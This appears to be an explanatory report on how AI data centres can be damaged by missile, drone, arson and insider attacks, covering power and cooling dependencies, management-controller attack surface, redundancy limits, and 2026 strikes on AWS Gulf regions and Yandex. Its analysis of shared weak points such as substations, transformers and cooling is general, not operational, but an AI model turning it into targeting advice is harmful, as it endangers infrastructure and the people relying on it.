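# Physical attacks on AI data centres: how the hardware behind AI can be damaged, and how cyber and physical risks combine

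## What an AI data centre is made of and what it depends on

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. AI accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do most of the computation. These chips constantly need electricity, cooling and network connections, so an attacker can stop or degrade an AI system by damaging equipment as well as by hacking software. Physical attacks on data centres include missile and drone strikes, arson and sabotage. They overlap with cyber attacks because computers control the pumps and switches on site, and because someone who can open a server can sometimes defeat its software protections.

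In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *When data centres become targets*, Jabbour's article for the World Economic Forum, describes this as the first time in modern conflict that large commercial data centres became explicit military targets. The harm an attack does depends on which part of a site it reaches and what else relies on that part.

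### From a question to a machine

A question typed into a chatbot travels over the internet to a particular building, and some providers let their customers choose roughly where that building is. Anthropic's *Data residency*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes two settings for each request. One keeps the computation on machines in the United States and costs 10 per cent more on recent models. The default allows any available location. Each reply records where the model ran. Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses rent models from many developers, gives finer control. AWS's *Regional availability* page lists three options. A customer can keep a request in one named region, such as London or Northern Virginia, keep it within a wider area such as the European Union, or let it go to any commercial region worldwide.

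Inside the building, the request reaches a rack, a tall cabinet of servers. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which the accelerators hold in memory. The largest models need more memory than one chip has, so each answer takes many chips working together. NVIDIA, the main maker of accelerators, links the 72 GPUs in its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack so tightly that software can treat them as one accelerator. The chips produce the answer a fragment at a time, a process called inference, and send it back over the network. Training, the earlier process that sets the weights, can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months.

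### Electricity in, heat out

Electricity reaches a large site from the high-voltage grid through a substation. A transformer there lowers the voltage, and switchgear (switches and circuit breakers) routes the power and cuts off any part that develops a fault. Further equipment lowers the voltage again on the way to the racks. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the path as a cascade in which each stage lowers the voltage and raises the current, until the voltage is less than one volt at the chip.

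Most sites have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the switchgear and the racks. Its batteries and electronics carry the load from when grid power fails until the generators, which usually burn diesel, start. This backup is rarely used. Song and colleagues cite a study in which UPS batteries were in use for less than 0.1 per cent of their working life. Some operators now leave it out. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company chose a location with very reliable grid power for one new AI site and did without a UPS or on-site generation for the GPUs, which saved money and construction time. Microsoft says the site's power can achieve 99.99 per cent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year.

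Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. In an ordinary data centre, fans blow cool air through the servers. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), air alone cannot cool a rack that draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts (kW), a level that GPU clusters now commonly exceed. Operators therefore pump liquid through metal plates that sit against the chips. The warm liquid flows to a coolant distribution unit, which transfers the heat to a second loop. Chillers or cooling towers then release the heat to the outside air. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that cooling can take 10 to 20 per cent of all the power a site uses.

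Power and cooling can fail together because pumps and chillers run on electricity. Accelerators without coolant must slow down or switch off, even if their own power supply is working. Sites with evaporative towers also depend on a supply of water. Microsoft's newer design avoids most of this dependency with a sealed loop, whose first fill equals a year's water use in 20 homes, but it still needs working pumps and chillers.

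Short links connect the GPUs within a rack, and a larger network connects the racks. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, describes three physically separate networks for computation, storage and management. Long-distance fibre connects the site to its users and to other sites. Subsea cables carry about 95 per cent of international data, according to Serck's *‘The cloud is physical’* (2026).

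Management systems matter a good deal for security because they turn digital commands into physical actions. Operational technology (OT) means computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, chillers, switchgear and generators. Servers have a smaller equivalent called a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer on the main board that lets operators remotely control power, fans and firmware (the low-level software built into hardware). An operator with many thousands of servers could hardly manage without BMCs, but an attacker who gained control of them would have the same powers. BMCs are part of the site's attack surface (all the points at which an attacker could enter or harm the system), along with the fence, the electricity supply and the maintenance contractors.

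### How an AI site differs from an ordinary one

The most visible difference is power density. TechRadar's *Megawatt-class AI server racks may well become the norm before 2030* gives 120 kW for a rack of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and Microsoft builds for about 140 kW. In 2025 NVIDIA displayed a design for 600 kW. Engineers already plan for racks of one megawatt (MW), which require different wiring. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a one-megawatt rack on the usual 48-volt supply would need about 20,000 amperes, and the copper to carry that would be impractically thick. At 800 volts the same rack would need 1,250 amperes. Song and colleagues say the industry is moving to 800-volt direct current for this reason, but they warn that such systems are worse at interrupting faults and so need more careful protection.

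Campuses have grown even faster than racks. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware alone. Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Cooling and other overheads would bring New Carlisle to around 1,240 MW on Epoch's usual assumptions. The largest site under construction should reach 2,263 MW for computing hardware in 2028. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but the sites are clearly growing. By its count, the computing capacity of the largest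 site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

At Microsoft's density, one gigawatt would supply roughly 7,000 racks, or half a million GPUs. Builders put so many in one place partly because messages between GPUs take longer when the GPUs are farther apart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, a message between GPUs in different racks takes seven times as long as one within a rack, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long.

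Training also makes the machines depend on one another in a way that ordinary cloud work does not. Each group of GPUs processes its own share of the data, then all the groups exchange results and update the model before any of them starts the next step. Meta's steps last about 20 seconds. A single failed GPU can halt the whole job, and a slow one delays it. Lablup's operators repeatedly withdrew servers just because they had slowed down. Because the GPUs work in step, a training cluster's power draw swings between near-maximum and near-idle, sharply enough to disturb the power grid. A traditional data centre runs thousands of unrelated tasks, so the rises and falls in their power use cancel out.

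### Losing a training run and losing a service

Operators protect a training run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and everything else they need to resume. If the run stops, they reload the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. If they save every *T* hours and failures come at random, each failure loses half an interval of work on average, or *N* × *T*/2 accelerator-hours on a cluster of *N* accelerators. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure would lose an average of 16,384 × 0.25, or 4,096 GPU-hours, and *Checkmate* (2025) gives the same figure. The run had 419 failures in 54 days, and *Checkmate* estimates that the repeated work cost up to $15 million, or about $36,000 per failure. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the loss, but saving them slows the training.

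Restarting also takes time, and at the largest scale this is the bigger problem. Salpekar and colleagues found that with 100,000 GPUs something fails every 18 minutes and a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes in every 18, or 44 per cent, for useful work. They divided the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that only the faulty group has to restart. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80 per cent.

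Training systems of this kind already tolerate regular hardware failures, and an attacker who disabled a few servers would add little to them. But recovery depends on spare machines nearby and a checkpoint that survives. Losing power or cooling to a whole building disables the spares too, and if the only checkpoints are in that building, a fire could destroy months of work along with the machines.

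When an AI service stops, everyone who depends on it, such as a hospital or a payments company, is harmed immediately and can't recover the lost time. Song and colleagues cite research on how much operators would in effect pay for electricity to keep different kinds of computing running. The value for interruptible work, such as training, was less than a tenth of that for services with guaranteed response times. Outages are also expensive at data centres in general. In survey data that Jabbour quotes from the Uptime Institute, an industry body, most operators put the cost of their latest significant outage above $100,000, and about one in five incidents cost more than $1 million. These figures come from peacetime faults and count the operator's losses, so they probably understate what a long outage would cost customers.

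### Four kinds of harm

Interruption is the mildest harm, because the equipment is intact and work resumes once power, cooling or the network returns. Lost data is worse and can be permanent, but copies are cheap compared with the machines, and a copy in another city protects against most ways of destroying the original. Destroyed equipment costs far more and can't be restored from a backup.

Epoch AI estimates that a frontier site typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion pays for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, land, and electrical and cooling plant. Hardware supply may be a greater obstacle than cost. LongYield (2026), an investor newsletter and therefore a weak source, gave delivery times of 36 to 52 weeks for Blackwell GPUs in May 2026. The evidence of a shortage is stronger further up the supply chain. The research firm SemiAnalysis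 finds that factories lack the capacity to meet demand for advanced processors and memory, and Liu and Liu, in *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea*, report that NVIDIA has tested versions of its next GPU with less memory than it had planned.

Large transformers take longer still. Power Magazine cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie from the second quarter of 2025, in which American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 for the type that connects a power station to the grid. For the biggest units, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports waits of three to five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. PwC analysts quoted in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) put the wait at up to four years. Switchgear is also scarce. A site could therefore have working accelerators but no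 way to power them because it lacks a part worth a small fraction of the site's value. These waiting times apply to new orders, so an operator that has a spare in storage, or can divert one from another project, could recover much sooner.

The fourth harm, stolen or corrupted computation, leaves the site running and may cause no visible damage. An intruder might copy a model's weights, use the accelerators for other work, or make them produce wrong results. Wrong results can be hard to trace even when the fault is accidental, and a deliberate fault could be at least as hard to find. During training on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without warning. All 37 came from seven servers, and some took days to investigate. In one case, the error affected only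 32 of the model's two trillion parameters.

### Redundancy, regions and availability zones

Redundancy means having more of something than a site needs, so that a spare can take over when one fails. A site that needs four chillers might install five, or it might have a second power line from another substation. The benefit depends on the spares failing independently. Suppose each of two power supplies fails to work one time in a hundred. If nothing links them, both fail together one time in 10,000. If they share a room and a flood disables both one time in a thousand, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the flood accounts for ten of those. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Such failures happen occasionally by accident, but an attacker can look for a way to cause one.

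Cloud companies apply the same idea to whole buildings. A region is a geographic cluster of data centres, divided into availability zones designed so that one can fail without taking down the others. AWS's *Availability Zones* describes each zone as one or more data centres with its own power, cooling and network connections. Zones in a region are up to about 100 kilometres apart, close enough for a customer to keep synchronised copies of its data in two of them. Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* describes a similar layout, with zones usually several kilometres apart and within 100 kilometres of each other.

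AWS lists the shared events that it designs zones to survive: loss of utility power or water, cut fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. These are all accidents and natural disasters with a limited reach. An enemy with several drones can choose targets in more than one zone, and Serck points out that one regional disruption could affect all the zones if they are only tens of kilometres apart. Customers can protect themselves by keeping a copy in another region, but that costs more and the law may forbid it. When a region fails, requests with a global setting can run in another region if machines there have room, but requests that a customer has confined to the failed region for legal reasons cannot.

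Zones give a large training run much less protection. A company can afford to keep a second copy of a service ready in another zone, but hardly a second cluster of half a million GPUs. Meta places separate groups of GPUs in separate buildings, and Microsoft connects its AI sites with dedicated fibre, which spreads the work somewhat. Both companies adopted these designs for scale and speed, and protection from attack is at most a side benefit.

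### Routes of attack

An attack's means and its effect can each be digital or physical, which gives four combinations. In a cyber-physical attack, the two differ. The attacker either uses computers to cause a physical effect or uses physical access to defeat a computer's protections.

| Means | Digital effect | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital** | Intruders copy a model, delete data or stop a service | False commands to OT shut down or damage power and cooling equipment; computing loads disturb the grid |
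| **Physical** | Access to a server, or a fault induced in its hardware, exposes secrets or corrupts results | Strikes, arson or sabotage destroy buildings, cables, power plant or accelerators |

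## Military strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine

A missile or an explosive drone can damage a data centre without any access to its computers. Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in the full-scale invasion of 2022, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), an article by the British charity Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS). Deliberate attacks on commercial sites came later, with Iran's strikes in March 2026. CEOBS cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026.

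### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles, including against Gulf states that host American bases. On Sunday 1 March, AWS reported trouble in its United Arab Emirates (UAE) region. According to EnterpriseAM, a regional business newsletter, for the first 24 hours AWS said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire". Two of the region's three availability zones went down, and on Monday a zone in AWS's separate Bahrain region also went offline. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that AWS took nearly 36 hours from its first report of disruption to confirm that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that another had struck close enough to a Bahrain facility to damage it.

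AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the structure of its buildings and cut power to its equipment, and that firefighting had caused water damage in some places, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Iran’s revenge*. Water and power loss can affect rooms that the blast and fire did not reach, so a single hit can disable far more equipment than it destroys.

Many of the AWS services that other companies build their products on became unreliable. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* lists the virtual computers that customers rent (EC2), the main file store (S3), two database services, a service that runs customers' code on demand (Lambda) and a monitoring tool. AWS's management console and command-line tools, which customers use to control their systems, were also disrupted. This made it harder for customers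 to move work elsewhere just when AWS was advising them to do so.

At the same time, customers of four large UAE banks, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, had intermittent trouble with mobile apps and phone banking. The National reported that it was unclear whether the damage at AWS was the cause. According to The Stack, an unnamed source told Reuters that the outage had affected financial institutions that rely on AWS. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a regional IT disruption without naming AWS. The AWS outage probably contributed to the trouble at some banks, though this is unproven for any particular bank.

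Chan called the disruption localised and limited compared with earlier AWS software faults, which had caused outages around the world. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged the damage moderate but the disruption extensive, from banking to consumer services. These accounts are compatible because a software fault can spread to every region that runs the same code, whereas a drone strike affects one place but may disrupt many services there at once.

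### Why the other zones could not take over

AWS designs its services so that losing one data centre has little effect. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that other data centres in the same zone can take over its work, and routinely do so to balance loads. He warned that if several fail, the remaining machines may not have enough capacity.

The same problem arises between zones. Suppose a region has three equal zones that share the work evenly. If one fails, the other two can carry the full load as long as each zone normally runs at no more than two-thirds of its capacity. For one zone to carry everything alone, each would normally have to run at no more than one-third, leaving two-thirds of the capacity idle. Operators rarely pay for that much spare hardware. With two zones down in the UAE, the third had little chance of absorbing all the work, even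 if it was undamaged.

Spare machines also don't help a customer whose only copy of its data is in the failed zone. Some customers must by law keep their data in their own country. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, by the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, describes them as choosing between losing the data to a missile and risking severe fines for sending it abroad. It suggests that governments may eventually have to change these rules.

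### From a one-day estimate to permanent loss

AWS first estimated that it would need at least a day to restore power and connectivity fully. This was far too optimistic, partly because the attacks continued. The *Financial Times* reported another drone strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, according to Georgia Tech, the American university. A second Bahrain zone failed that month, which took the whole region offline. The cause of the later damage is less certain. Amazon did not immediately answer when Reuters asked whether drones had hit the facilities or landed nearby. The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war* reported that the extent of the damage was unknown.

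At the end of April, AWS said restoration would take several months and that it had suspended billing in both regions, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that some workloads in the UAE still ran normally, but AWS said the region could not reliably support customers' applications. AWS urged customers to move everything they could still reach and restore the rest from backups elsewhere.

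On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that some of the loss was permanent. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes separate notices for the two regions. In the UAE, AWS could not restore resources and data held only in one of the three zones, and it was still working on the other two. In Bahrain, it could not restore anything held only in that region, because the damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what the backup design could withstand. A customer in Bahrain who had kept copies in two zones could therefore have lost both, so accounts that describe the loss as affecting two facilities understate it.

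*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reproduces a statement in which AWS said that most customers had by then re-established their operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible. The company did not say how many customers had failed to do this or how much data they lost. It promised an update on the UAE in the coming months and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

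### Iran's reasons and later threats

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to Haranas. Armed forces use commercial clouds, and *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes private technology companies playing a steadily growing role in warfare. But a company's military contracts do not show what runs in a particular building. AWS said that businesses, financial institutions and government entities relied on the affected services. Public reporting has not established whether military work ran at the three facilities, or whether the strikes interrupted any.

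Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reported that Iranian state media later shared a list of "enemy" targets. According to Georgia Tech, the American companies Iran named include Microsoft, Google, Oracle and NVIDIA. On 2 April state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but this claim is weaker evidence than a company's own report of damage. CSIS reports that a strike on 11 March also hit a data centre in Tehran linked to the state-run Bank Sepah, which held salary records.

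The threats continued after the fighting paused. In October 2026, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the subsea cables connected to them would be targets if the war resumed. Damage to the cables could prevent distant customers from using a data centre even if the building itself was unharmed. *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, by an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Google cannot reasonably promise their Gulf customers that the disruption will not recur.

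### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia began a series of strikes on commercial data centres in Ukraine on 23 September 2026. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that at least six data centres were damaged, including sites run by MiroHost, Parkovy and Data Group. The independent Russian news outlet Meduza reports in *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) that the strikes damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, and that Russian forces attacked some of them more than once.

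Ukrainian officials said that a strike on 23 September cut fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. The attacks also damaged infrastructure of the major telecoms providers Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom, so not all the lost connections can be attributed to data centres.

Russia's Defence Ministry claimed that the sites processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. Meduza reports that many observers instead see the strikes as part of a wider campaign to put pressure on Ukraine's residents and destroy its economy. Russian forces were also hitting bridges, petrol stations, shopping centres and warehouses at the time. Both explanations could be true, because a commercial data centre can serve military and civilian customers at once.

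### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Yandex is Russia's largest technology company, with businesses in search, email, taxis, payments and cloud computing. Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centres within a few days. On the night of 7–8 October they started a fire at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, and the site shut down completely. The following night they struck Kaluga, south-west of Moscow, and "completely disabled" several modules, according to the company statement in Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). On the night of 10–11 October they hit Vladimir, east of Moscow, and that site also went offline. Antoniuk reports that the three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 MW.

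After the first attack, it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the data centre, because the building stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant with defence customers and Kyiv had not commented. Two more strikes on Yandex within three days made an accident unlikely. President Volodymyr Zelensky then acknowledged the attacks and described them as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes them as part of an existing campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses need, though the campaign had not previously included data centres.

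Yandex coped better with losing one data centre than with losing three. After the Sasovo strike, the internet monitoring group NetBlocks measured Yandex's network connectivity at about 70 per cent of normal. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, Yandex said it had moved work to its other facilities, which were operating normally, though customers might be unable to create new resources. After the Vladimir strike, the cloud platform went into what the company called emergency mode. Yandex advised customers to consider other recovery plans and not to rely only on switching between parts of its own cloud. It also reached agreements with three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to help customers move.

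The outages disrupted email, taxi bookings, food orders and payments for ordinary Russians, and in some homes the Alice voice assistant and connected devices stopped working. Retailers, internet providers, an online psychotherapy service and the Russian part of TikTok also had outages because they used Yandex's machines. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but the company has not disclosed how many lost service. On 10 October it changed its terms to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes, which may leave some of those customers without compensation.

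The campaign soon went beyond Yandex. In the week after the Vladimir strike, Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) also reports a strike on a server farm of the social network VKontakte, which brought the number of Russian regions attacked to five. It reports persistent failures in payments, navigation and cloud services. An attack on an unfinished site interrupts few or no services, but it can delay new capacity, especially if it destroys electrical equipment that takes a long time to replace.

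Zelensky also suggested that the strikes had reduced the activity of Russian bots, the automated accounts that post on social media. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that others soon disputed this. Supporting the claim would require a count of the accounts' activity before and after the strikes. It would also require evidence that their operators had used the damaged servers, because a drop in activity could have other causes.

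### What Yandex recovered

Yandex lost much less data than the scale of the outage first suggested. By 28 October engineers had restored access to 96 per cent of the data on Disk, Yandex's consumer file store, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026). On 19 November the figure was 99.55 per cent and all the main functions worked again, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026). Yandex stressed at that point that files users could not open were not necessarily lost. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 99.99 per cent by 2 December, eight weeks after the first strike.

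Business customers of Yandex Cloud did worse. The company restored 97.16 per cent of their data but said the remaining 2.84 per cent was beyond recovery, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates that this could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex says customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. It has since turned backups on by default and is spreading its cloud over new, independent sites, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). These figures come from Yandex, which has an interest in reassuring its customers, although its admission of permanent loss gives them some credibility.

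Experts quoted in the Russian press estimated that replacing the equipment damaged in the strikes would take about six months, while experts cited by Euronews said it could take months or years. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

### The disputed damage to Yandex's supercomputers

The struck sites also held the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its AI models. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. Chervonenkis, the most powerful, ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but later fell out of the top 100 as sanctions made upgrades difficult. All three run on NVIDIA A100 accelerators from 2020. American export controls make it hard for Russia to buy more, so the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI.

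T-invariant, a Russian science outlet, interviewed four independent specialists for an article that Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). All four were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity, mainly because of smoke. Some data centres save energy by cooling their servers with outside air. In a fire, that air can carry soot past the filters and onto the circuit boards. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so it can bridge the narrow gaps between contacts and cause short circuits. Other combustion products corrode the metal. The specialists thought that cleaning could take months and that replacing NVIDIA chips could take years.

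Yandex contradicted this on 26 October, saying that the drones had not damaged any of its three supercomputers and that it had moved them all and was installing them at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the machines work independently, so Yandex can place them in different locations.

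Neither account is conclusive. The specialists reasoned from the cooling method and the fires, and published before Yandex had reported on the machines' condition. Yandex could inspect the machines, but it is not a neutral source, and soot can cause corrosion that appears only later. Moving the machines suggests that the company considered them worth saving, but doesn't show that every accelerator works. A clearer test would be whether the supercomputers return to their earlier performance.

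### Does the vulnerability argument hold?

Drawing on the Gulf and Russian strikes, the Council on Foreign Relations argues that data centres are an especially vulnerable part of AI's attack surface because they are large, fixed in place and have integrated systems. It adds that they are hard to replace because they are expensive and slow to build.

Size is the least convincing of these characteristics. Data centres have averaged about 100,000 square feet, a little more than a football pitch, and the Stargate campus in the UAE, which Iran has threatened, was originally meant to cover ten square miles. A bigger site is harder to hide and to defend along its boundary. But a drone strike destroys only what the blast, fire, smoke and water reach, which may be a small share of a large campus. Kaluga is Yandex's largest data centre, and the strike there disabled only part of it, whereas Sasovo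 and Vladimir stopped completely. Whether the damage reaches something the whole site shares, such as its power supply, matters more than the site's size. Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes large AI campuses with dedicated power and transmission lines as a new class of strategic target.

The evidence that a fixed location makes data centres vulnerable is stronger. An attacker has time to find a data centre and can strike it again, as Russia did with some Ukrainian sites. Yandex's three damaged data centres are in different regions, much farther apart than the zones in an AWS region, but the distance helped little because all three were within reach of Ukrainian drones.

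The work and hardware in a data centre can be moved, though. Most of Amazon's customers moved their work abroad, and Yandex had removed its supercomputers within three weeks of the first attack. This would be harder for the largest AI sites. The computing hardware at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, for example, uses about nine times as much power as the combined capacity of the three Yandex sites. A company that saved the accelerators from a campus of that size would still need somewhere with enough electricity and liquid cooling to run them.

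Integration explains the most about what happened. In Bahrain, a drone put a zone out of action without hitting the building. In the UAE, fires led to water damage. If the specialists are right about soot, the cooling system can spread it to rooms the fire never reached and cause damage there. Integration also extends outside the building. Yandex's taxi bookings, payments and home assistants all failed because they depended on the same few sites.

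Like data centres, refineries and power stations are large, immobile and tightly integrated. Data centre operators, however, can copy data to another continent in advance, which nobody can do with a refinery's equipment. But advanced accelerators are scarce, and a country under export controls may be unable to replace them. The Council's argument is therefore strongest for sites that hold scarce accelerators and weakest for cloud services that already keep distant copies. An attacker who wanted to slow AI development would need to destroy the hardware, but most of the proven losses in 2026 were of data and services.

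### Pollution from burning and flooded sites

Most coverage of these attacks has focused on lost services. CEOBS points to pollution as another harm and describes the risks as poorly understood. Operators build many data centres close to large populations. There are more than 12,000 data centres in 179 countries, and as AI increases demand for them, a future war could expose more communities to pollution.

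When a data centre burns, its cable insulation and plastics produce toxic smoke, which can include hydrogen chloride, an irritant gas. Damaged lithium-ion batteries can release hydrogen fluoride, which is more dangerous, and they sometimes reignite after firefighters have put them out. The large stores of diesel kept for generators can burn or leak into soil and drains. Water used to fight the fire can carry fuel, coolant additives and metals off the site.

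The harm from a data centre fire depends on what burned, how long it burned and where the wind blew. Without measurements of air, soil and water around the struck sites, nobody can say whether residents of Sasovo or the Gulf cities were exposed to harmful levels of pollution. Because of this uncertainty, repair workers may also have to treat the soot in a burned hall as hazardous before they can assess the machines.

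### Comparing the cases

The losses varied with how many sites failed together and with what customers had stored elsewhere.

| Case | What the attackers hit | Known losses | Duration | Effect on AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon, UAE** | Two facilities directly; two of three zones went down | All data held only in one zone | Began 1 March; repairs still under way in September | Not measured |
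| **Amazon, Bahrain** | One facility through a nearby strike; a second zone failed in April | All data held only in the region | Whole region offline from April; next update due in early 2027 | Not measured |
| **Ukraine** | At least six data centres, plus telecoms infrastructure | Internet access for about 100,000 households, among other services | Unclear | Not measured |
| **Yandex** | Three of its six data centres | 2.84 per cent of cloud customers' data | Main Disk functions back within six weeks; new equipment may take six months | Three supercomputers out of use for at least two weeks; lasting damage disputed |
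| **Sberbank** | A site under construction | Part of a future data centre | Unclear | Possible delay to new capacity |

Amazon had far greater resources than Yandex but reported a broader permanent loss, at least in Bahrain. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon gave no percentage and the Gulf sites suffered further damage over several weeks. Customers of both companies did well if they had a distant backup.

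Russia is the only case with good evidence of lost AI computing. The Sasovo supercomputers stopped on 8 October and Yandex was still installing them elsewhere on 26 October, so it lost at least 18 days of their work. Galushkin lost at least 15 days. If Yandex is right about the condition of the machines, the strikes delayed its training runs by weeks or perhaps a few months. If the specialists are right, Russia has lost accelerators that it may need years to replace. Even then, the effect on the leading AI developers would be negligible. A Kremlin-aligned university puts Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race.

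## Arson, sabotage and insiders: attacks by individuals and small groups

Attackers without missiles or military drones have to get into a data centre, find help from someone who works there, or damage something outside the fence that the site needs. As early as 2007, British newspapers reported an alleged al-Qaeda plot against a London internet hub. But so far, individuals and small groups have done much more damage to power lines and substations than to data centres.

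### Inside and outside the fence

Breaking a few servers would not stop a large site. To do that, an intruder would have to reach equipment that the whole site shares, which operators usually keep behind further locked doors.

Employees and contractors already have access to parts of a data centre. *Media and communications Sector terrorism threat assessment* (2026), by Pool Re, the British reinsurer that covers terrorism losses, describes how staff could let an attacker in. In a building that several companies share, one company's staff could also use their access to reach another's data. Hostile groups may try to recruit insiders for either purpose.

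There is little public evidence of how often this happens. In a 2026 survey by the industry association AFCOM, more than half of data centre professionals named human threats as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). But that category combined insiders with outsiders, and the survey measured opinions rather than incidents. None of the cases below is known to have involved an employee, although a company might prefer not to publicise an attack by its own staff.

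Power lines, substations and fibre-optic cables extend for many miles beyond the site, and nobody can guard all of them. Bloomberg Government reports that some data centre companies now build their own substations. The companies can protect these, but the lines beyond them still belong to the grid. Damage to those lines also affects everyone else they supply, and homes and shops may lose power for days while a data centre with generators keeps running.

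### A bomb plot, a threat and a fire

The best-documented plot against a data centre is that of Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon site in Virginia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers* describes how he told a confidential source about the plan in January 2021 and sent a list of possible targets the next month. He hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet" and believed that the servers worked for the FBI, the CIA and other agencies. The source introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives supplier. In April, agents arrested Pendley after he collected what he thought were bombs. He pleaded guilty in June and was sentenced to 10 years in prison in October 2021.

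Pendley picked the target, but the source offered to help him obtain explosives, and the devices were fakes. The case is therefore good evidence that he intended an attack, but weak evidence that he could have carried one out. He also greatly overestimated what the attack would do. Destroying one building could have killed people and badly disrupted some customers, but it could not have taken down most of the internet, because Amazon spreads its cloud over many regions.

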